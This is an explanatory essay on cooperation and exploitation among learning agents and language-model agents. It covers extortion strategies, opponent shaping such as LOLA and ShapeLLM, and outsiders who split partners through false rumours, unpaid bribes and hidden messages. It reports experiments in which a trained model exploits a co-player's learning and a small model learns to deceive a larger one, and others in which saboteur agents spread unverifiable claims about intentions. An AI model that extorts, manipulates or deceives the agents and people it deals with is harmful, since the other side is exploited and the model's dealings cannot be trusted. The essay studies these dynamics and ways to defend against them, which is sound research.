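People often turn down an extortioner's terms even though accepting would earn them more. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous, without being told what they were playing against. The students cooperated in 34% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 68% with the generous ones, although the reward for cooperating was about the same. The extortionate programs outscored their human co-players, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones did.

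A third of the students who faced an extortioner did not cooperate at all in the last ten rounds, which punished the program at their own expense. Against the harsher extortioner, a 10% cut in cooperation cost a student about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had influenced their decisions.

This resistance may depend on believing there is somebody to punish. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people knew they were playing a computer and played long enough to learn. Extortion earned more than generosity, and more than half of the extortioners averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. An agent that cares only about its own score resembles the people in these experiments more than it resembles Hilbe's students.

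The extortioner's incentives also matter. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people try to extort one another but succeed only when extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, cooperation breaks down. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) reports from earlier experiments that people who resist may give up when the extortioner receives a bonus for coming out ahead. A firm that wants its agent to beat a rival, not just earn well, gives that agent a similar incentive.

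Chen and Fu's main result is that against some fixed strategies, which they call unbending, an extortioner earns less the more it demands, so its best reply is to offer an equal split. The table compares what an extortioner and its co-player earn when the co-player gives in completely and when it plays one unbending strategy, tit for tat with a 20% chance of forgiveness. All figures are averages per round with the standard payoffs.

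| Extortion factor | Extortioner, if the co-player gives in | Co-player that gives in | Extortioner, if the co-player is unbending | Unbending co-player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal split) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 1.60 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 2.29 | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 2.43 | 1.14 | 1.53 | 1.05 |

If the extortioner never changes its strategy, an unbending co-player gets 1.33 instead of the 1.60 it could have had by giving in. The unbending player comes out ahead only if the extortioner adapts in response to its own payoffs. The outcome therefore depends more on which side adjusts to the other than on which strategy is cleverer. When Chen and Fu let both sides adapt, players could enforce fairness even if they learned quickly, provided they stayed unbending to some degree.

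### Shaping the way a co-player learns

An extortioner in Press and Dyson's sense sticks to one rule and waits for its victim to learn, whereas a shaper changes its own behaviour to influence what its co-player learns next. Researchers call the shaper's approach opponent shaping, and it began as an attempt to make learning agents cooperate.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first such method, known as LOLA. They compared it with naive learning, in which an agent treats its co-player as a fixed part of the environment. Call the agent's adjustable parameters θ₁ and its co-player's θ₂, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total payoffs, which depend on both. A naive learner repeatedly adjusts its parameters in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest:

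θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁,

where ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to its own parameters and α is the step size.

A LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is about to take a naive step of its own, η∇₂V₂, and maximises the payoff it expects after that step. This adds a term to the update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent would gain from a change in its co-player's behaviour, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's behaviour alters its co-player's next learning step.

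A simple case shows what the extra term does. Suppose an agent returns a share k of its co-player's cooperation, and the co-player cooperates in a share c of the rounds. With the standard payoffs, the agent averages 1 + (2 − k)c and the co-player 1 + (2k − 1)c. For any given c, lowering k raises the agent's average, so a naive agent learns to return less and less. Once k falls below 1/2, cooperating lowers the co-player's average, and the co-player learns to stop.

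The LOLA agent also considers that a higher k makes cooperation more rewarding for its co-player. The combined push on k is

−c + 2η(2 − k).

At k = 0.8 and c = 0.5, this is −0.5 + 2.4η, which is positive if η is above about 0.21. The agent then reciprocates more out of self-interest, because doing so teaches its co-player to cooperate. If the co-player learns more slowly than that, the same self-interest leads the agent to reciprocate less, because the immediate gain outweighs the effect on the co-player's learning.

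In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA agents learned something close to tit for tat, whereas pairs of naive learners ended up defecting against each other. LOLA agents also earned more than naive learners and had the highest average in a tournament between learning methods. Piche and colleagues' method for training reciprocating language models belongs to the same line of research.

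A LOLA agent has to know or estimate its co-player's parameters, its payoffs and how it learns. LOLA assumes that the co-player is a naive learner. Willi, Letcher and colleagues point out in *COLA* (2022) that this is false when two LOLA agents meet. Each then behaves "arrogantly", as if it could shape the other without being shaped in return. LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead.

### Shaping without inside knowledge

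*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed these requirements by treating shaping as a larger game, in which each move is a choice of how to play a whole match. After each match, the co-player learns from it by whatever method it uses, and the shaper chooses how to play the next one. The shaper's score is its total over all the matches, so it can accept early losses if they lead to larger gains later. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find a good way to play the larger game by trial and error, so the shaper needs no formula for how its co-player learns.

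According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a shaper facing a naive learner plays tit for tat until the learner cooperates consistently, then alternates between extortion and outright defection. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that two shapers trained against each other settle on reciprocity instead, so they usually cooperate.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi tested whether language models can do the same in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). They applied their method, ShapeLLM, to Gemma 2, the small model that Tennant and colleagues had trained. Two copies of the model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in episodes of 20 rounds, choosing each move by producing a single letter. One copy, an ordinary learner, saw the moves of the previous round and updated its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, after every episode.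 The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of all the outcomes over five episodes, and it updated its weights only after the fifth, to increase its total payoff. Its training therefore rewarded it for changing its co-player in ways that raised that total.

Each player got 3 for mutual cooperation instead of the standard 2, and a lone defector got 4 instead of 3. The other two payoffs were standard. The researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds, then had each trained pair play 100 games. For the last row of the table, they raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6.

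| Pairing | First agent, per round | Ordinary learner, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Learner with extra information and ordinary learner | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper and ordinary learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Shaper with a bonus for mutual cooperation and ordinary learner | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The scores of 3.96 and 0.10 imply that the learner cooperated in nearly every round while the shaper cooperated in about 3%. The learner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. With these payoffs, even the greediest extortioner could have earned at most 3.67, because it has to keep cooperation worthwhile for its victim. The shaper earned more by exploiting the learner's habits. During training, it first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing.

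A likely reason the learner did not go back to defecting is that an agent that almost always cooperates rarely tries anything else, so it gets little evidence that defecting would score higher. The final scores describe the agents after 200 to 300 cycles of training. A learner that explored more or trained for longer might have gone back to defecting.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper won only because it saw more of the history. In an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes, they gave an ordinary learner a count of all the outcomes so far in the episode. Both agents still scored 1. The extra information was not enough without training that covered several of the co-player's updates.

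The exploitation hardly depended on how cooperative the learner was at first. Shapers earned between 3.95 and 3.99 against learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The result was less extreme when the prompt presented the payoffs as a table, where the shaper earned 3.50 and the learner 0.53. The method also worked in matching pennies, a game of pure conflict in which a player that chooses at random cannot lose on average. The shaper won 0.99 a round in that game, almost the maximum of 1.

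The same technique can benefit both sides if the shaper aims for cooperation. With the bonus for mutual cooperation, the shaper taught an ordinary, selfish learner to cooperate, which nearly tripled the learner's score. Shaping also helped in the stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by hunting a stag together but each can play safe by hunting a hare alone. Ordinary learners settled for hares in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30 out of 4. When one player was a shaper, both averaged 3.96.

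The choice of reward needs care, though. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered rewarding the shaper for the sum of both payoffs, but this shifted the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its co-player defects. Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian model was open to exploitation for the same reason.

### Agents whose weights do not change

ShapeLLM and LOLA both influence how a co-player's weights change. Operators usually fix a language-model agent's weights before deploying it, so a co-player cannot retrain it. The agent can still adapt to what it has seen in a conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this adaptation alone makes an agent vulnerable.

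The agents were small neural networks trained from scratch on the prisoner's dilemma, not language models. The first agent trained on 100-round matches against randomly generated strategies that remembered only the previous round. It learned to identify what sort of co-player it faced and switch to the best reply during the match. Its weights were then frozen, and a new agent trained against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its tendency to adapt within a match.

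Weis and colleagues subtracted 1 from each of the standard payoffs. With the 1 added back for comparison, the extortioner earned about 1.9 a round with one training method and 2.25 with another. The second figure is above the 2 each player would get from mutual cooperation, and not far below 2.5, the most an extortioner in Press and Dyson's sense can earn.

When two of these extortioners played each other and kept learning, they moved towards cooperation, whereas two fixed extortioners end up defecting permanently. Each learner pushed the other to cooperate more during a match, and training then reinforced the change. With the second training method, however, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

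Agents also learned to cooperate if they spent half their matches against another learner and half against random strategies from the start. They ended in mutual defection if Weis and colleagues trained them only against each other, or told them at the beginning of each match who the co-player was. An agent that already knows its co-player does not need to learn from the co-player's moves, so the co-player has little to shape. In this experiment, private information about strategies therefore helped produce cooperation, and making agents impossible to steer removed the pressure that had led them to cooperate.

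We don't know how much of this applies to deployed language models. The networks had learned only this game, and had learned to pursue the best reply. A language model also picks up habits from human writing and from later training. If it behaves like Hilbe's students, who resented unfair terms, extortion may fail. If it always cooperates, a co-player can exploit it by defecting, without having to steer it.

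A short negotiation may also leave too little time for extortion to be worthwhile. Compared with fair cooperation, an extortioner with a factor of 2 gains only 0.2 in each round that its victim gives in, and loses 1 in each round that the victim refuses. If the victim refuses for four rounds, it must then give in for twenty more before the extortioner recovers its losses.

An agent with fixed weights that starts every conversation afresh cannot gradually form bad habits over hundreds of encounters, as the learner in ShapeLLM did. But anyone with access to a copy can practise against it as often as they like, and a trick that works once will probably work again. Piche and colleagues' small model learned to deceive GPT-OSS-120B in this way. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that the danger of forming bad habits returns if agents train on data from their own interactions. A lasting memory of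 past conversations could have a similar effect, because a co-player could build trust in one conversation and exploit it in another.

An adaptive agent would avoid the worst cases if it stopped cooperating whenever its average score fell below what it can secure alone. The learner that ended up with 0.10 had no such rule. But this rule would not stop a moderate extortioner, which leaves its victim with 1.6. To resist that, the agent also needs some idea of a fair share and a willingness to lose points defending it.

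## The case that whoever sets the payoffs and controls the messages can split partners

Two agents with sound strategies can still betray each other if a third party changes what they stand to gain or what they believe about each other. In a common version of the prisoner's dilemma, two robbers each face a year in prison. The police then offer each robber one year off his sentence for betraying the other, whose sentence grows by two years. The robbers had nothing to gain from betrayal before the offer, and they can't agree on a response because they are held in separate cells.

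*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) describes how outsiders who would lose from other people's cooperation prevent it by sabotaging communication, paying bribes or imposing penalties. Its examples range from labour disputes to imperial rule. For AI agents, the outsider could be a rival firm or the company that runs the marketplace where the agents meet. If this view is right, a better strategy gives an agent little protection while someone else sets the payoffs and controls the messages.

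### How much doubt ends cooperation

Suppose two agents play a repeated game that has a 0.75 chance of continuing after each round, so it lasts four rounds on average. At the start, each agent chooses either to cooperate until the other defects and then defect permanently, or to defect in every round. The table shows an agent's expected total earnings under the standard payoffs.

| | Partner is a conditional cooperator | Partner always defects |
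|---|---|---|
| **Agent is a conditional cooperator** | 8 | 3 |
| **Agent always defects** | 6 | 4 |

Two conditional cooperators each earn 2 a round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8. When a conditional cooperator meets a constant defector, the cooperator gets 0 in the first round and the defector gets 3. Each expects 3 more from the later rounds, which brings the cooperator's total to 3 and the defector's to 6. Two constant defectors expect a total of 4 each.

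In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent does better by defecting whatever its partner does. Here, it does better by matching its partner's choice, so the game has become a stag hunt and the decision to cooperate depends on trust. The essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* argues that many apparent prisoner's dilemmas are stag hunts once one accounts for repetition, reputation and contracts.

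If the agent thinks its partner is a conditional cooperator with probability p, cooperation is the better choice when

8p + 3(1 − p) ≥ 6p + 4(1 − p), or p ≥ 1/3.

For other continuation probabilities δ, the agent needs confidence p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ in its partner. This threshold is 11% at δ = 0.9 and 67% at δ = 0.6, so partners who expect a short relationship are the easiest to split.

An outsider can do this with a false report. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that its partner is honest, then hears that the partner is a cheat. If the agent thinks such a report is four times as likely to be made about a cheat as about an honest partner, its confidence drops to 27% and it defects. An agent that started at 90% would still be 69% confident and would keep cooperating. It would defect only if it thought the report was more than 18 times as likely to be made about a cheat.

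An agent that has seen its partner cooperate knows that the partner does not always defect. But the partner could still be about to start defecting, and the same calculation then applies from the current round onwards. The outsider therefore does better to make claims about the partner's plans, which past behaviour cannot fully disprove.

When both agents receive a false report that the other will defect, both defect in the next round, and each takes the other's defection as confirmation. Permanent retaliation, which protects an agent from a partner that really cheats, then keeps the two from cooperating again.

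Doubt about the outsider's aims can have a similar effect. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models an aggressor that attacks one of several possible victims. The others have to guess whether it has a grievance against that victim or will attack them next. If they decide it has a grievance, they stay out, and the isolated victim surrenders. Higher attack costs make this more likely, presumably because the others infer that an aggressor willing to bear them has a particular reason to attack that victim.

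### A promise that costs nothing

Money is harder for an agent to ignore than a rumour. Suppose an outsider publicly promises a single payment of 3 to whichever agent defects while its partner cooperates. Defecting against a conditional cooperator is now worth 6 + 3 = 9, more than the 8 from cooperating. Defecting against a constant defector is still worth 4, compared with 3 from cooperating. Defection is now the better choice whatever the agent believes about its partner, so both defect and together lose 8 compared with cooperating. The outsider pays nothing, because neither agent defected against a cooperator.

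Any promise above 2 would have worked. The outsider needs only enough money for one payment, because two agents cannot both be the lone defector, and it pays nothing if both defect. But an outsider that bribes only one partner has to pay, because the other is still cooperating when the first defects.

Recognising the trick does not help the agents. An agent may realise that nobody will ever collect the money, but that is because its partner will defect too. If it expected its partner to cooperate, it could collect the 3 by defecting.

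Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, worked out how far this method reaches. Their outsider cannot change the rules, force anybody to act or fine anybody. It can only promise payments that depend on what the players do, and the players believe it. The letter k stands for the most it will actually have to pay to bring about the outcome it wants, assuming only that players avoid dominated moves. For an outcome z, the lowest possible k is

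k(z) = the sum, over all players, of the most each could gain by departing from z alone.

An outsider can bring about a Nash equilibrium for free, because no player gains by changing strategy alone. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved the reverse: any outcome an outsider can bring about for free is already an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the outsider must pay 2 to bring about mutual cooperation, because each player could gain 1 by defecting. In the repeated example, mutual defection and mutual cooperation are both equilibria, so the outsider can bring about either for free.

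A well-meaning outsider can therefore use the same method to keep the partners together. It could promise slightly more than 1 to any agent that cooperates and is betrayed. Cooperating with a defector would then be worth just over 4, so each agent would do better to cooperate whatever its partner does, and the outsider would again pay nothing. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's own example, which is also benign, two agents each choose between a fast server and a slow one, and sharing either halves its speed. The outsider gets them to choose different servers, without paying anything, by promising one agent 10 if both pick the fast server and the other agent 10 if both pick the slow one.

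If a hostile outsider and a friendly one make their promises at the same time, each agent does best by doing the opposite of what its partner does. The friendly promise no longer secures cooperation, but the hostile outsider may now have to pay what it promised.

*K-Implementation* assumes that players reason about the promise. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (2021) extends the idea to players that learn from their results, using methods that eventually do as well on average as the best single move would have done. A designer who can adjust the payoffs before each round can make such learners choose its target moves in nearly every round. It changes the payoffs only for when players stray from those moves, and its average cost per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The designer of a game can therefore steer an agent that adapts, just as a co-player can.

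An outsider can also make money from the threat alone. In *Game Manipulators* (2023), a manipulator threatens to distort the game with extra rewards unless a player pays a fee. In the repeated example, the hostile promise would lower each partner's payoff by 4, so each would pay up to 4 to prevent it.

Sometimes the outsider does pay, but less than the partners would have got by staying together. Spier and Che (2008), in *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement*, study a defendant who faces several plaintiffs with fixed costs of going to court. Suppose two plaintiffs each have a claim worth 10, and a trial costs 8, which they would share. Going to trial together would leave them with 6 each, or 12 in total. The defendant offers the first plaintiff slightly more than 6, and the first plaintiff settles. The second would now have to pay the whole cost of a trial, which would leave only 2, and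 so accepts slightly more than that. The defendant has settled both claims for about 8. Spier and Che found that plaintiffs do worse the more of them there are.

### Bribing voters with money they never collect

The unpaid promise became well known as an attack on blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain without a central authority. A blockchain cannot directly check facts about the outside world. SchellingCoin, one proposed remedy, has users vote on such a fact and pays a reward P to everyone who votes with the majority. A voter who expects the others to be honest therefore expects to earn P by voting honestly too.

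In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2015) used an idea by Andrew Miller to describe how an attacker could make these voters lie. Suppose the true answer is 0. The attacker promises to pay P plus a small amount, ε, to everyone who votes 1, but only if the majority votes 0. The table shows what a voter earns.

| | Voter chooses 0 (true) | Voter chooses 1 (false) |
|---|---|---|
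| **Majority chooses 0** | P | P + ε |
| **Majority chooses 1** | 0 | P |

Voting 1 pays more in both rows, so the majority votes 1 and the attacker owes nothing. Buterin points out that this works even if every voter is convinced the attack will fail, because the attacker has taken on the risk of failure.

Buterin considers several defences, including large deposits that voters in the minority would forfeit when a vote is close. The promised bribe would then have to exceed the deposit, so the attacker would need to show that it had far more money. He also considers an agreement in which 51% of voters tell the truth while 49% lie and collect the bribe. But each truthful voter would earn more by joining the liars, so the agreement breaks down.

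Bitcoin has a similar weakness. When Buterin wrote, adding a block to the accepted branch of the record earned 25 bitcoins. An attacker could promise 25.01 to anyone who worked on the attacker's false branch, payable only if that branch lost. Yet Bitcoin had survived, and Buterin suggests that its users may be altruistic enough to make attackers doubt they would succeed. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* also argues that the original voting scheme may be somewhat resistant to bribery.

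The attack depends on a promise to pay people for helping only if their help was not enough. *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* notes that smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that make payments automatically, make such promises possible. A software agent that can read the program has much less reason to doubt the promise.

### Leniency for the first cartel member to confess

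Competition authorities deliberately split the partners in price cartels. The firms agree to charge more than they would in competition, although each could gain by undercutting the others. Leniency programmes let the first firm to confess escape the fine that the others pay.

Suppose that two firms expect to earn 8 each from a cartel and 4 each from competition, and that the fine is 6. A firm that confesses alone gets 4 and leaves its partner with −2. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first and expects 1. Silence is the better choice only if a firm thinks its partner has more than a 3 in 7 chance of staying silent. Without leniency for the first to confess, a firm would never gain by confessing.

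An open investigation makes the offer much stronger. If the authority has a 50% chance of proving its case without help, two silent firms expect only 3 each. A firm that confesses alone still gets 4, so each firm does better by confessing, whatever its partner does. In 1993 the United States began granting amnesty even after an investigation had started, and economists regard this as one of the most important innovations in antitrust policy.

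More than 50 countries and jurisdictions have since adopted leniency programmes. South Africa's was receiving about three applications a month by 2009–10, and cartel members were already queuing outside the Spanish authority's door a week before its programme opened in June 2008. Firms do accept the offer, but we can't tell from these figures whether fewer cartels exist, because nobody can count the ones that remain secret.

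Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers can see every cartel. Under a leniency rule, participants generally form fewer cartels, report more of them and charge lower prices. Evidence from real markets is less consistent. In 2009, Miller concluded that the American programme deterred cartels, but Brenner found no evidence that the European one worked. Ormosi's 2014 estimates suggest only a small effect on detection. *Strategic leniency*, an analysis of 42 cases that the European Commission investigated between 2010 and 2018, found that the European reform of 2002 did not immediately disrupt cartels.

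The results are weaker partly because confessing has consequences the authority does not control. The OECD points out that leniency applicants incriminate themselves and may then face claims for damages in civil courts. Leniency is meant to split partners, but it can also help a cartel. A lower expected fine makes it cheaper to collude for a while and then report, and members can enforce the agreed price by threatening to report anyone who undercuts it.

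### Rumours and hidden messages among language models

Few studies have directly tested an outsider's bribe on language-model agents. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) tests bribes only between members of a group, who can offer one another money with a note attached and can pay the leader that decides whom to punish. There is more evidence on controlling messages.

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, had 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents trade three goods over 200 rounds. Each agent could produce only one good and needed the other two. It could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. A neutral mediator could carry out trades for the agents. The researchers added saboteurs from round 51 and rewrote their instructions several times to make them do more damage.

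Lies that the agents could check against the public record of trades did little harm. The most damaging saboteurs mentioned a real trade and added a claim about intentions, for example that a partner had traded fairly but was saving its best prices for somebody else. They also made attractive offers and then failed to deliver. Between rounds 51 and 100, honest agents traded 28.5% less with each other than in a run where the saboteurs only cheated. Over the whole run, honest agents earned 13.3% less.

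This fits the theory, since the agents could verify the trade but not the motive. But the evidence is weak because Ng and Shen ran each version only once. In the run with the crudest saboteurs, honest agents earned 14% more than in the comparison run, so chance alone might produce a difference as large as the reported damage. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the rumours from that of the false offers.

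A larger experiment shows that what models are told about a partner affects how often they cooperate with it. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Before playing, each model was told that a questionnaire had shown its partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about it. These reputations were assigned independently of how the partner then played, so many were misleading. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated 58.5% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 33.4% with those described as competitive.

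The models differed in how well they corrected a false first impression. Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash adjusted more to what the partner did, while reputation influenced GPT-4o almost as strongly as the partner's moves. Newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) relied mainly on the partner's strategy and reputation, so a false report probably still sways them somewhat.

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested a setup close to the prisoners' separate cells. Four language models played a stag hunt for five rounds. Each earned 10 if all four hunted the stag. An agent that hunted the stag without the full group earned nothing, and one that hunted a hare earned 3 whatever the others did. Hunting the stag is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least a 30% chance that all three others will join, which requires about 67% confidence in each of them. Every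 agent broadcast one word before choosing. In earlier work on the same game, one-word broadcasts had raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7%.

In an experiment by El Mir and colleagues, the whole group cooperated in 70% of rounds when every agent could see all the messages. This fell to 5% when the agents were told that they could see only their two neighbours' messages, and to 0% when they were told that one central agent saw everything and the others saw only that agent's messages. When the same limits applied but the agents weren't told, the group cooperated in 100% of rounds under the first limit and 80% under the second. El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation fell because the agents knew messages were hidden, not because they had less information.

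That conclusion needs some caution because the version without the warning also left out the number of players, so the agents may not have realised that anyone was missing. Cooperation also rose from 70% to 100% even when every message was visible, so part of the improvement came from the wording. Still, an outsider that wants to divide such agents may not need to block or forge messages if it can convince them that others are talking privately.

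A liar's position also mattered. In the version with a central agent, one member always promised to hunt the stag and then hunted a hare. The honest agents chose the stag 13% of the time when this liar was at the centre and 28% of the time when it was at the edge.

Whoever sets the payoffs may also be able to influence language models by multiplying every payoff by the same number, although in game theory this leaves the incentives unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that such scaling substantially altered how often five commercial models cooperated. It often made some models cooperate more and others less, and the effect depended on the language of the prompt, so a designer would find it hard to predict. The bribe needed to change a model's choice may also differ from the amount the theory gives.

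### What lets partners hold together

The unpaid promise works only if the agents believe it. If they think the outsider will pay with probability b, betraying a cooperator is worth 6 + 3b, which exceeds 8 only if b is above 2/3. They have good reason to doubt the promise, because the payment falls due only when the scheme has failed and the outsider has nothing left to gain. Promising more can make up for some doubt, as can placing the money with a trusted third party. The outsider must also be able to see who defected. Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that when players have private information about what each outcome is worth to them, an outsider cannot always steer them without paying.

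Partners who can talk may be able to exploit the outsider's promise by staging a betrayal, collecting the 3, sharing it and going back to cooperating. In that round, the pair earn 3 from the game and 3 from the outsider, compared with 4 from ordinary cooperation. If the betrayer hands over 2.5, it expects a total of 9.5, more than the 9 it would get by keeping the money and ending the partnership. The other agent expects 8.5, compared with 8 from ordinary cooperation. The arrangement can therefore hold without a contract if the agents can pay each other and the outsider makes its promise only once. Larger groups of strangers, like Buterin's voters, have no such partnership to protect.

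Talking also helps when the outsider rewards one partner for abandoning the other. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) studied this with 522 people in groups of three. A leader could take 6 from one person. Half of that was lost, and the leader could give 1 of the remaining 3 to the other person as a bribe. The attempt failed only if the victim and the bribed person both paid to resist. Among strangers who could not talk, leaders seized money 92.5% of the time in the later rounds. The figure fell to 75.3% when the two could privately tell each other whether they meant to resist, and below 45% when they also stayed together for 50 rounds.

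The beneficiary's message mattered most. Joint resistance succeeded at most 4% of the time when the beneficiary did not signal that they intended to resist, and 48 to 70% of the time when both partners did. The messages were not binding, and a selfish beneficiary would never have resisted in a single round, so Cason and Mui attribute the result to people willing to give up money to stop the leader. An agent that cares only about its own score might accept the bribe.

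Repeated play without private talk helped the partners less, because leaders could use it too. In one treatment, nine leaders met resistance from the beneficiary alone in the first round, and eight of them made that person the next victim. When Cason and Mui hid from the leader which partner had resisted, successful joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. Hiding the partners' information from each other would instead have helped the leader.

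A short conversation can build trust between a person and a machine. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot. Exchanging messages once before the game raised their cooperation from 49% to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point more. A platform that blocks that first exchange could considerably reduce cooperation without changing the payoffs.

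A promise to stay loyal is less reliable when the bribe is large and the relationship is about to end, because an agent then loses nothing by breaking it. A binding agreement can help by making a betrayer pay its partner a penalty. In the repeated example, the penalty only has to exceed the outsider's promise minus 2, so a penalty slightly above 1 would be enough to counter a promise of 3.

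## The case for changing the rules of the interaction

A penalty for betrayal changes the rules of the interaction without changing the agents. Some game theorists think protection should generally work this way. If an agent may care only about its own score, cooperating with it is safe only when the rules make cooperation its highest-scoring choice.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoopEval* for changing the rules of interaction between language-model agents. They do not want protection to depend on developers and users choosing to make their models cooperative, especially since earlier studies found that models with stronger reasoning cooperated less.

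Good intentions might not be enough. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a game in which two agents each supply half of a service at a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 if its own half is the worse one, or 2 if the halves are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, its partner then does best by dropping to 5, and so on until both choose 0 and get 2, which is the only equilibrium. The same thing happens when quality ranges from 0 to 1,000, even though the bonus is then tiny compared with the quality that the agents and the public both want.

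Tewolde and colleagues look for rules that would help even fully selfish agents. The rules must leave agents free to play the original game and bring in no money from outside. Ordinary conversation meets both conditions but does not solve a single-round prisoner's dilemma in theory, because each agent still does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Contracts, mediators and reputation systems can solve it.

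### Contracts

A contract is an agreed payment between agents that depends on the actions they take. Suppose two agents agree that a lone defector will pay its victim 1.5. The standard payoffs then become:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Agent defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns more than defecting, by 2 to 1.5 against a cooperator and by 1.5 to 1 against a defector. This makes cooperating the dominant move, so neither agent needs to trust the other. Any payment above 1 would work, because defecting always earns exactly 1 more than cooperating in the original game. If both agents cooperate, neither pays anything.

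Both sides have to accept the contract before it takes effect. Tewolde and colleagues cite the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, who showed that cooperation still fails in the prisoner's dilemma if players can only commit to payments unilaterally.

*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that can agree on binding transfers of reward before they play. It proves that if every agent sees the whole situation and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the highest possible total payoff. In such an equilibrium, no agent would gain by changing its strategy at any point, even after an unexpected move, so the equilibrium cannot depend on empty threats.

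The prisoner's dilemma shows why this works. Without a contract, each agent gets 1, so an agent that receives an offer will accept any terms that leave it with more. The agent making the offer therefore does best by proposing terms that lead to mutual cooperation, because that produces the largest total to divide.

Haupt and colleagues also tested the idea on learning agents, in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources. However, finding good terms is harder than agreeing to them. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) note in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that Haupt and colleagues, in an earlier version of their work, fixed in advance what would trigger a payment, and the agents learned only the amount.

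The theorem concerns the total payoff, and the agent that proposes the contract can keep nearly all of the gain. It could add a clause charging the other agent 0.99 to sign. After both cooperate, the proposer would have 2.99 and its partner 1.01. The partner is better off than without a contract, but this is still exploitation of the slow kind, like that of an extortioner. Letting several agents propose contracts is not a simple fix, because it can break the guarantee of an efficient outcome.

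A market could instead allow only contracts that treat everyone alike. In *CoopEval*, a contract attaches the same payment to a move no matter who makes it, so two agents that both cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma always get 2 each.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party with a public plan, and agents may delegate their decision to it. Suppose it cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. The table shows what the agent in each row earns.

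| | Co-player delegates | Co-player cooperates itself | Co-player defects itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Agent cooperates itself** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects itself** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than acting alone, and when the co-player also delegates, it is better than defecting. The agents need no money for penalties and no future rounds in which to retaliate.

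Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator and selfish agents together by reinforcement learning. The two agents in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated less than 1% of the time without the mediator. When it was available, they delegated to it 96 to 97% of the time, and when both did so, it learned to cooperate for them in 98% of cases.

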